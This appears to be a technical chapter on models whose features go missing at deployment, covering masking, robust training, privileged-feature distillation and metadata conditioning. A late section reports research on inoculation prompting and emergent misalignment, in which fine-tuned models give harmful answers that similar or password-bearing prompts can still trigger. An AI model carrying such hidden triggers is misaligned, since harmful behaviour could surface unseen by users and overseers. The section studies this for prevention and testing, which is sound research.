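When a value arrives too late, an earlier one can sometimes replace it. A hospital can use diagnosis codes from previous admissions, and the desk could use the tag on the customer's last closed ticket. The earlier tag is a new feature, so the training rows must contain it too. If the desk fed last month's tag into the old model, the model would multiply the odds of escalation by 90, as if a reviewer had just read the new ticket. Tickets from new customers will have no earlier tag.

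### If the feature is sometimes missing

For a feature that is present in some live cases, removal throws away useful information. Suppose that *X*₁ in the linear example arrives for a random half of live cases and the software enters zero for the rest. The exact mean squared errors are:

| Model | *X*₁ present | *X*₁ missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Retrained without *X*₁ | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
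| One linear model, trained with half of *X*₁ blanked | 1.67 | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| Two models, one with *X*₁ and one without | 1 | 1.9 | 1.45 |

Using two models does not reduce accuracy when the feature is present, but the live system must tell a missing value from a real one. The number of models also doubles with each feature that can go missing, so ten features could require 1,024 models.

Catoire and colleagues discuss a version of this method in which each model learns from every row that has at least the features it uses. The model for blank tags can therefore learn from tagged tickets, with the tag column removed. In their simulations, its error came close to the lowest possible when the gaps were unrelated to the outcome once the recorded values were known. The method did worse when a row's completeness was itself informative about the outcome.

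The alternative is to train a single model with *random masking*. This means replacing the feature with the live system's blank value in a random share of the training rows, preferably choosing new rows on each pass through the data. The model then has to learn to predict both with and without the feature.

How much this costs when the tag is present depends on whether the model can distinguish a blank from a "no". For the ticket whose text implies 50%, and with tag and text independent given the label, a model that has learned the training data perfectly gives a blank these scores:

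| Share of training tags blanked | Blank counts as "no" | Blank has its own value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | Undefined |
| 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 36% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If a blank counts as "no", a ticket that a reviewer judged ordinary also gets the higher score, although 9% would be correct. With a separate value for blanks, that ticket keeps its 9%. So the missingness indicator, which was useless when every training row had a tag, becomes useful once the team masks some of the tags.

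### Choosing the masking rate

If a feature is missing in a share *m*ₛ of training rows and a larger share *m*ₜ of live rows, Zhou and colleagues show that the team should blank a share

*r* = (*m*ₜ − *m*ₛ)/(1 − *m*ₛ)

of the values that remain. For example, if the customer's plan is missing from 10% of training rows and 40% of live ones, *r* is 0.3/0.9, or one-third. Blanking a third of the remaining 90% brings the total to 40%. If the feature is always missing in live use, *r* is 1, which is the earlier case of blanking every row. If live data has fewer gaps than the training data, *r* is negative and masking can't reproduce the live pattern.

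When blanks look like zeros, the team can't count them. It can estimate *r* by dividing the share of nonzero values in live data by the share in training data and subtracting the result from 1. If "looks serious" falls from 9.9% of training tickets to 5% of live tickets, *r* is about 0.5. With 1,000 live tickets, chance could move this estimate by about 0.14 in either direction.

The formula assumes that each feature goes missing at random and independently of the others. If phone tickets are always missing both the plan and the product, the team should blank both together on phone tickets. If the team is unsure how often features will be missing in live use, it can try several masking rates and compare the results on a validation set with the expected gaps.

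Zhou and colleagues also prove that in linear regression, randomly masking the feature and scaling up the surviving values to compensate has the same effect as penalizing the feature's squared weight. The penalty is proportional to *m*/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the masking rate. That ratio is 0.25 at a rate of 20%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%, so very high rates discourage the model from using the feature even when it is present.

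### Recent tests on tables with missing values

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, measured how models cope with new gaps in ten public datasets. These are average AUROCs for tests in which some of the gaps depended on the values in other columns:

| Model and training data | No test values missing | 15% missing | 30% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, complete data | 0.912 | 0.823 | 0.753 |
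| XGBoost, 15% missing | 0.903 | 0.886 | 0.863 |
| MIRRAMS, complete data plus masking | 0.919 | 0.893 | 0.876 |

Training XGBoost on data with missing values lowered its score by 0.009 on complete test data and raised it by 0.110 when 30% of the test values were missing. Increasing the share of missing values in training to 30% made the model slightly worse in all three tests.

MIRRAMS is a neural network that trains on each row and on a copy with a random 20% of the values masked. It learns to predict the label from both, and when its prediction for the original row is confident, it also learns to make the same prediction for the copy. Masking did not reduce its accuracy on complete data. Its score on that data fell from 0.919 to 0.908 without the label loss on masked copies, and to 0.914 without the loss that matches the two predictions. Lee and colleagues suggest that masking reduces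 overfitting. In separate tests on three datasets, masking some values generally helped, but masking too many hurt.

Schema-1, a more recent model for tabular data, uses the pattern of missing values directly instead of filling them in. *Data Language Models* (2026) reports that with 70% of test values missing, Schema-1 had a higher average AUROC over 15 datasets than any competing system, including MIRRAMS, had with 50% missing.

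These results are encouraging for unreliable data sources but are weaker evidence about `reviewer_tag`. Both studies spread the gaps over many columns, so other columns can often make up for a missing value. That differs from losing the single most informative column from every row, and a model can do well on average while still relying heavily on that column.

### Adjusting a linear model directly

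For linear regression, Zhou and colleagues derive the weights that masking would eventually produce, without blanking any rows. Least squares uses the average product of each pair of features and the average product of each feature with the label. The first set of averages can come from live data because it doesn't involve labels. The second comes from the training data, with each feature's average multiplied by 1 − *r* for that feature.

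In the example where *X*₁ is missing half the time, this gives weights of 0.55 and 0.18 instead of 3 and 1, and the errors in the third row of the earlier table. The paper's main formula has *r* where the derivation gives 1 − *r*, so implementing it as printed would set every weight to zero when nothing had changed.

The method assumes that the features and the label have the same relationship in training and live use, that each feature goes missing at random at a constant rate, and that no feature is missing from every training row. It works well when these assumptions hold. On the two artificial datasets where the unadjusted linear model did worse than guessing, the adjustment reduced its error to 0.19 and 0.21 of the label's variance, almost as low as the error of a linear model trained on labeled live data.

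The gains were smaller on three datasets with real features and artificial labels. When live data had at least as many gaps as training data, the adjustment reduced the error from 0.437 to 0.422 on census data, from 0.371 to 0.339 on bank data and from 0.350 to 0.316 on thyroid data. Random masking did at least as well on all three, with errors of 0.420, 0.338 and 0.293. Masking also works with other types of model, though it made little difference to XGBoost on two of the three datasets.

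On real hospital data, both methods made things worse. The team trained models to predict death within 48 hours at one hospital and tested them at another:

| AUROC | Second hospital to first | First hospital to second |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Direct adjustment | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Random masking | 0.555 | 0.511 |

Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals probably differ in their patients as well as their records, and that doctors may order tests according to a patient's condition. If a treatment is actually less common at one hospital, their methods would handle it as if it were under-recorded. They suggest using the methods around a sudden change in record-keeping at one site, where the patients stay much the same. Even then, a team should check the adjusted model on some labeled live cases before using it.

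### If nobody knows which features will fail

All of these repairs require some idea of which features will be missing. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) instead trains a linear classifier to withstand the loss of any *K* features. It assumes an opponent who sees the model's weights and, in each row, sets to zero the *K* features whose loss would do the most harm.

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. Feature *j* then contributes *y* times its weight times its value to the correct answer, and the sum of these contributions is the row's *margin*. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) penalizes any row with a margin below 1. Globerson and Roweis first subtract the *K* largest contributions, so the penalty for a row becomes

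max(0, 1 − margin + sum of the *K* largest contributions).

Suppose the tag contributes 3 to an escalated ticket's margin and three words contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The margin is 3.6, and a standard SVM penalizes only margins below 1, so this ticket adds no penalty. With *K* = 1, the opponent deletes the tag, the margin falls to 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. A larger weight on the tag can't reduce this penalty, but larger contributions from the words can. The full method sums these penalties over all rows, adds the usual penalty on large weights, and minimizes the total by quadratic programming.

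Globerson and Roweis tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse, such as 4 and 9, with 50 training images per digit. They deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images, and the method's error rose less than an SVM's. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels deleted, the best *K* was only 25, which makes sense because random deletions do less harm than deliberate ones.

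On a public set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, the method filtered spam better than an SVM even with no features deleted, so protecting against deletions did not visibly hurt performance. But the SVM may have overfitted, since the training set had only 50 emails. On a second collection, from one author's mailbox, the method beat the SVM with up to 20 features deleted. With more deletions, neither method did better than always choosing the more common class.

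A disconnected database affects the same column in every row, whereas this opponent can choose different features for each row. Globerson and Roweis also consider an opponent who must delete the same *K* features from every row. That is closer to the support desk's problem, but the obvious solution checks every possible set of *K* features, and there are more than 40 billion ways to choose 10 features out of 57.

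In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) extend an alternative approach from earlier work by Dekel and Shamir. They assign each feature an importance value and limit the total value that the opponent can remove. They also cap the size of each weight, which encourages the model to rely on many features. They formulate training as a linear program, and for larger datasets they offer a faster algorithm that is slightly less accurate.

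One of their experiments closely resembles `reviewer_tag`. They created 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and added two exact copies of the resulting label as extra features. When they removed one copy from the test data, both an SVM and their method made no errors, because the other copy was still there. When they removed both, the SVM was wrong 47.7% of the time, nearly as bad as a coin toss, while their method was wrong 22% of the time. The best possible rate was about 20%. But they had given the two copies high importance values and allowed the opponent to remove both, so the method's settings already singled out the features at risk. Someone with that information could presumably have done about as well by deleting the two columns and retraining.

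On real data, their methods did about as well as Globerson and Roweis's on spam and breast-cancer records. They did better on digits, where neighboring pixels contain much of the same information. But when all pixels in one digit dataset had equal importance values, even an opponent with a small allowance could ruin the performance of every method they tested.

Training for the worst case can be too cautious. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) trained models for the average effect of random blanking and found them more robust than Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method on handwritten digits. *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) found the same for an SVM trained with random blanking, especially when more than half of the pixels were missing. Both studies blanked test pixels at random, which favors training with random blanking, and both chose the blanking rate using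 validation images with the same share of pixels blanked as the test images. Random blanking is probably the better choice for a team that can estimate its live gaps this well. Worst-case training makes more sense when someone is deliberately removing the most useful features, as spammers do when they reword messages to get past a filter.

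## Using a training-only feature on purpose

A feature that live cases lack can still improve a model, as long as the deployed model does not need it. A *privileged feature* is one that engineers knowingly use in training even though it will be unavailable in live use. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the feature must carry information about the label that the regular features do not. `reviewer_tag` meets this condition, so the support desk could in principle use it this way.

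### Holding a result's position constant

People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a page, which is a problem for an app store that trains its ranking model on users' clicks. Suppose the store usually shows a photo app first, where 20% of people click it, and a chess app fifth, where 10% do. If first place multiplies the odds of a click by 4 compared with fifth place, only 5.9% of people would click the photo app in fifth place, so the chess app is more appealing. A model that ignores position ranks the photo app higher anyway, and the additional clicks the app gets in first place seem to confirm that ranking.

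*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to engineering practice at Google, recommends including an app's position in the list as a feature in training. In live use, engineers leave position out or give every app the same default value, because the system has to score the apps before it can rank them.

In a logistic regression, the log-odds of a click are the sum of a part for the position and a part for the app. The position part accounts for the factor of 4, so the app part doesn't include it. A default position adds the same amount to every app's log-odds. With first place as the default, the photo app scores 20% and the chess app 31%. With fifth place, they score 5.9% and 10%, so the chess app ranks higher with either default.

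Replacing *X*₁ with a constant did great damage in the earlier linear example because *X*₁ still varied and affected the label in live use. The app store wants to compare apps as if they were all in the same place, so a constant is the correct input.

The method also needs training data in which each app appears in different positions. If every app had always kept its position, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the photo app got its clicks from its appeal or from its place on the page.

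Position must also have roughly the same effect on every app. Suppose first place multiplies the photo app's odds by 4 compared with fifth place, but the chess app's by only 1.5. A model that learns this interaction scores the photo app at 20% and the chess app at 14% if the default is first place, but at 5.9% and 10% if it is fifth, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary default. Zinkevich therefore advises keeping the position part of the model separate and never combining position with features of the document. The default then doesn't affect the ranking, although the model can learn only an average effect of position.

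### The age of a training example

YouTube's recommender used a constant to correct a different bias (Covington and Adams, *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, 2016). The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) explains that a model trained on past viewing favors the past.

For example, suppose the training data cover four weeks. An old video's weekly share of views was 8%, 4%, 2% and then 1%, while a new video had no views until the last week, when its share was 8%. A model without information about time learns the averages, 3.75% and 2%, and recommends the old video.

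The engineers therefore gave the model the age of each training example, which is the time between the viewing and the end of the training period. This differs from the age of the video, as the reading notes *Covington 2016* point out. In live use the feature is always zero or slightly negative because the model is predicting from the very end of that period, as *2016-Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2023) explains. In the example, a model that has learned the weekly pattern would now predict about 1% for the old video and 8% for the new one.

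Unlike position, this feature has to interact with the other features, because adding the same amount to every video's score could never move a new video above an old one. The interaction is safe here because zero is the true age of a live request, and the training data contain plenty of examples with ages close to zero.

### A teacher with the extra feature and a student without it

A constant is not enough for `reviewer_tag`, because the tag describes the ticket itself. Yang and colleagues summarize a more general approach, *learning using privileged information*, which Vapnik and Vashist proposed in 2009. Their version of the support vector machine, SVM+, uses the training-only features to estimate how much error to expect on each training row, which helps it tell easy examples from hard ones. If a reviewer wrote "looks serious" on a calm message, the wording of that ticket is probably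 misleading, and the model should not distort its text weights to fit it. The model makes this allowance only during training, so it doesn't need the tag for live tickets. According to Yang and colleagues, later tests found that the benefit depends heavily on details such as preprocessing and how the analyst splits the data.

In 2016 Lopez-Paz and colleagues connected this idea with *distillation*, in which one model, the *student*, learns from the predictions of another, the *teacher*. Their teacher received only the privileged features. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Privileged Features Distillation at Taobao Recommendations*, gave the teacher the regular features as well. If *x* stands for the regular features, *z* for the privileged ones and *y* for the label, the student *f* minimizes

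(1 − λ) · *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λ · *L*(*g*(*x*, *z*), *f*(*x*)).

Here *g* is the teacher, and *L* is a loss that grows as the student's prediction moves away from its target. The first term compares the student with the true label, and the second compares it with the teacher. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Only the student, *f*, is used live, and it does not take *z* as an input.

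Among tickets whose text implies a 50% chance of escalation, an accurate teacher predicts 98.9% for those with the tag and 9.2% for those without it. These predictions average 50%, which is what the student should learn. They also vary less than the labels, which are all 0 or 1 (a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the labels), so the student has slightly steadier targets.

### The results at Taobao

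Xu and colleagues used the method for two tasks on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. One model predicts clicks for about 100,000 candidate items within milliseconds. Its privileged features describe the user's history with items like the candidate, such as recent clicks in the same category. These features are available in live use but take too long to process for every candidate. The other model predicts whether a user who clicks on an item will buy it. Its privileged features include the time the user spends on the item's page, which nobody knows until after the click.

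The table gives each student's AUROC, with the teacher's in brackets:

| Teacher | Clicks, one day of data | Purchases, 30 days of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6625 | 0.9040 |
| Privileged features only | 0.6637 (0.6687) | 0.8965 (0.9651) |
| Regular features only, larger model | 0.6704 (0.6892) | 0.9052 (0.9058) |
| Both kinds of feature | 0.6712 (0.6921) | 0.9084 (0.9901) |
| Both kinds of feature, larger model | 0.6745 (0.7110) | 0.9082 (0.9911) |

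In purchase prediction, the teacher with only privileged features had a high AUROC, but its student did worse than a model trained without a teacher. Xu and colleagues suggest that people look at expensive items for a long time but rarely buy them. Without price as an input, a teacher will score these long views as likely purchases.

In live tests, the click model raised Taobao's click measure by 5.0% and the purchase model raised its conversion measure by 2.3%. The purchase result is better evidence that privileged features help, because the purchase model's teacher was no larger than its student. The click model's teacher was larger, and the table shows that a larger teacher helps even without privileged features.

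Training two models can double the compute needed. The team trained them together and had them share most of their input processing, which added only 3.6% to the training time of the purchase model. They kept λ at zero at first, because an untrained teacher would have interfered with the student's training.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

It seems natural to choose the privileged feature that predicts the label best. Yang and colleagues tested this on Amazon's search logs, where the task was to rank the products that people would buy. They scored the results by NDCG, which rewards a ranking for putting the right items near the top, and set a model with no teacher to 1:

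| Privileged feature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Added to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |
| All three, with one teacher each | Not reported | 1.112 |

The add-to-cart feature produced the best single teacher but not the best student. The three students differ by less than 0.01, and the results don't include error margins, so this is weak evidence that the cart feature was worse than the others. The results do show that a much better teacher may barely improve the student. The advantage over simpler methods was also small. A model that learned to predict clicks and then purchases, with no teacher, scored 1.077.

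A controlled experiment on public search data gave a clearer result. The team generated labels from relevance ratings plus random noise, and a privileged feature from the same ratings *and the same noise*. As they made the feature more predictive, the student improved at first and then got worse.

If the training-only feature is identical to the label, the teacher copies the label, and its predictions are as noisy as the labels the student already has. A `reviewer_tag` that matched the label almost perfectly would therefore be useless to the student.

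Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem for linear models. Let the label be the sum of effects from *d*ₓ regular features, effects from other features with total variance *V*, and noise with variance σ². The teacher has *d*_z of the other features, which account for *V*_z of the variance. With *n* labeled cases and *m* unlabeled ones, the expected squared error in the student's weights is approximately

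*d*ₓ(σ² + *V* − *V*_z)/(*n* − *d*ₓ − *d*_z − 1) + *d*ₓ*V*_z/(*n* + *m* − *d*ₓ − 1).

The first term comes from variation that the teacher cannot explain. The second comes from variation that the teacher can explain but the student cannot, and this variation is spread over the unlabeled cases too.

One of the paper's simulations uses noise with a standard deviation of 15 and ten privileged features with weights of 10, 9, and so on down to 1. If there are also 10 regular features, 30 labeled cases and 1,000 unlabeled ones, the formula gives an error of 321 with no privileged features, 200 with the six strongest and 254 with all ten. Adding the last four raises the error because they explain little and the teacher has to estimate a weight for each of them from the same 30 labels.

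The theorem therefore explains why too many weak features do harm, but not why a single feature can do harm by being too predictive. For a fixed number of features, the error given by the formula keeps falling as *V*_z rises. The theorem assumes that privileged features are independent of the label's noise, but in the experiment they shared that noise.

**Much of the benefit depends on unlabeled cases.** If teacher and student are ordinary linear or logistic regressions, fitted to the same labeled rows with no penalty on large weights, the student ends up with exactly the weights it would have had without a teacher. This is because the fitted teacher's errors, multiplied by any regular feature, sum to zero over the rows, so replacing the labels with the teacher's predictions doesn't change the equations for the student's weights.

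The support desk would need tickets that have a tag but no outcome yet, or a more complicated model. Yang and colleagues likewise found larger gains when positive labels were scarce and most of the data had no labels.

### Source addresses in language-model training

A large language model spends most of its training in a stage called *pre-training*, learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They used plain documents for the last 10% because users don't normally supply an address.

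They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and tested them on ten sets of questions, without addresses:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 |
| Addresses on a random 90% of the data | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90%, then none | 56.7 |

A model trained without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the method matched it with a third less data. The second row shows the usual damage from a feature that goes missing. The final phase repairs this damage and leaves the model better than one trained without addresses.

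Replacing each address with a random code worked equally well. The model apparently benefits from knowing which documents come from the same site, regardless of the site's name.

The one-point improvement is modest, and about half of it comes from a single test, OpenBookQA. Three of the ten scores fell. The team had the resources for only one run of each experiment, although it also found gains with other model sizes and other collections of text. It did not study how the method interacts with the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

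Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a case where metadata does serious harm. They generated artificial sentences from 32 possible combinations of grammar rules and put codes for some or all of the rules in front of half the training sentences. Then they gave each model the beginning of a sentence, without codes, and measured how often it completed the sentence correctly:

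| Rules given in training | First 5 tokens | First 10 tokens | First 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| All 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 |

Models trained with many codes had not learned to infer the rules from a few tokens. Given a longer opening, they caught up, and some did slightly better than the model trained without codes. Average next-token loss was about the same for all the models, so a team that checked only the loss would have missed the failure.

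Random masking did not prevent the problem, even though it left half the training sentences without codes. But the models had no final training phase without codes, and real web pages differ greatly from these sentences. The result is a reason to test short prompts after metadata conditioning, though it doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' models fail on them.

### Instructions that appear only in training

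With *inoculation prompting*, an instruction used only in training can keep a language model from learning something unwanted, just as a strong feature like the tag can keep a model from learning weaker ones.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on a small dataset of answers to math problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they instead put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

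They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behavior, and on rare occasions they gave harmful answers.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment with an ordinary shortcut, they trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. They recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut by adding an instruction, only during training, stating that reviews in the ambiance category have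 higher sentiment. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse, so the wording has to describe the actual shortcut.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the original model and picking the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behavior. How strongly an instruction did this correlated with its later benefit at between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. The method failed with a model that had not learned to follow instructions.

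The method is also brittle. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the method much less effective. Early experiments suggested that it weakens with longer training. Somebody also has to describe the unwanted behavior in advance, so the method can't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

More seriously, the behavior may remain in the model. Tan and colleagues found that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring back harmful answers in a model inoculated against insecure code.

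In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed that inoculation prevented misalignment on standard questions in three datasets, and that prompts similar in form to the training instruction still triggered it, even when they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but remained when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Those conditions are closer to the reinforcement learning in which Anthropic has used inoculation for production models.

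*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a version called stratified inoculation prompting. This method reduces how much the unwanted trait leaks into ordinary use, but the model still shows the trait when a prompt asks for it. An extension called backdoor dilution substantially weakens the model's response to the training instruction but doesn't eliminate that response. Another extension ties the trait to a password, so the instruction has much less effect without the password.

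### Testing with the feature absent

Xu and colleagues avoided the support desk's mistake by scoring the student without the privileged features and comparing it with a model that had never used them. A team that deliberately uses a training-only feature should decide on this comparison before training. If the student doesn't score higher than the other model, the feature should be left out of the training data, even if it improves the teacher.

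When the feature is position, removing it from the test is not enough, because position also influenced the clicks in the held-out data. In the app store's logs, people clicked the photo app 20% of the time and the chess app 10%. The model that ignores position predicts exactly these rates, while the corrected model, with fifth place as its default, predicts 5.9% and 10%. The corrected model therefore scores worse on the held-out data, even though it is the better model. A fairer test is to show a small share of users the apps in random order, or to compare the two models in live use.

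A model that uses example age should be tested on data from after the training period. In a random sample from the same four weeks, most views are days or weeks old, so a model with its age set to zero would score lower because it predicts today's tastes. Zinkevich recommends splitting data by date in general, for example by training on data up to January 5 and testing on data from January 6 onward.

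With language models, it is harder to say when the feature is absent, because a user's prompt can resemble the training data without repeating it. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string. A test of an inoculated model should therefore include paraphrases of the training instruction, an instruction that says the opposite, and prompts in the same format as the training data.
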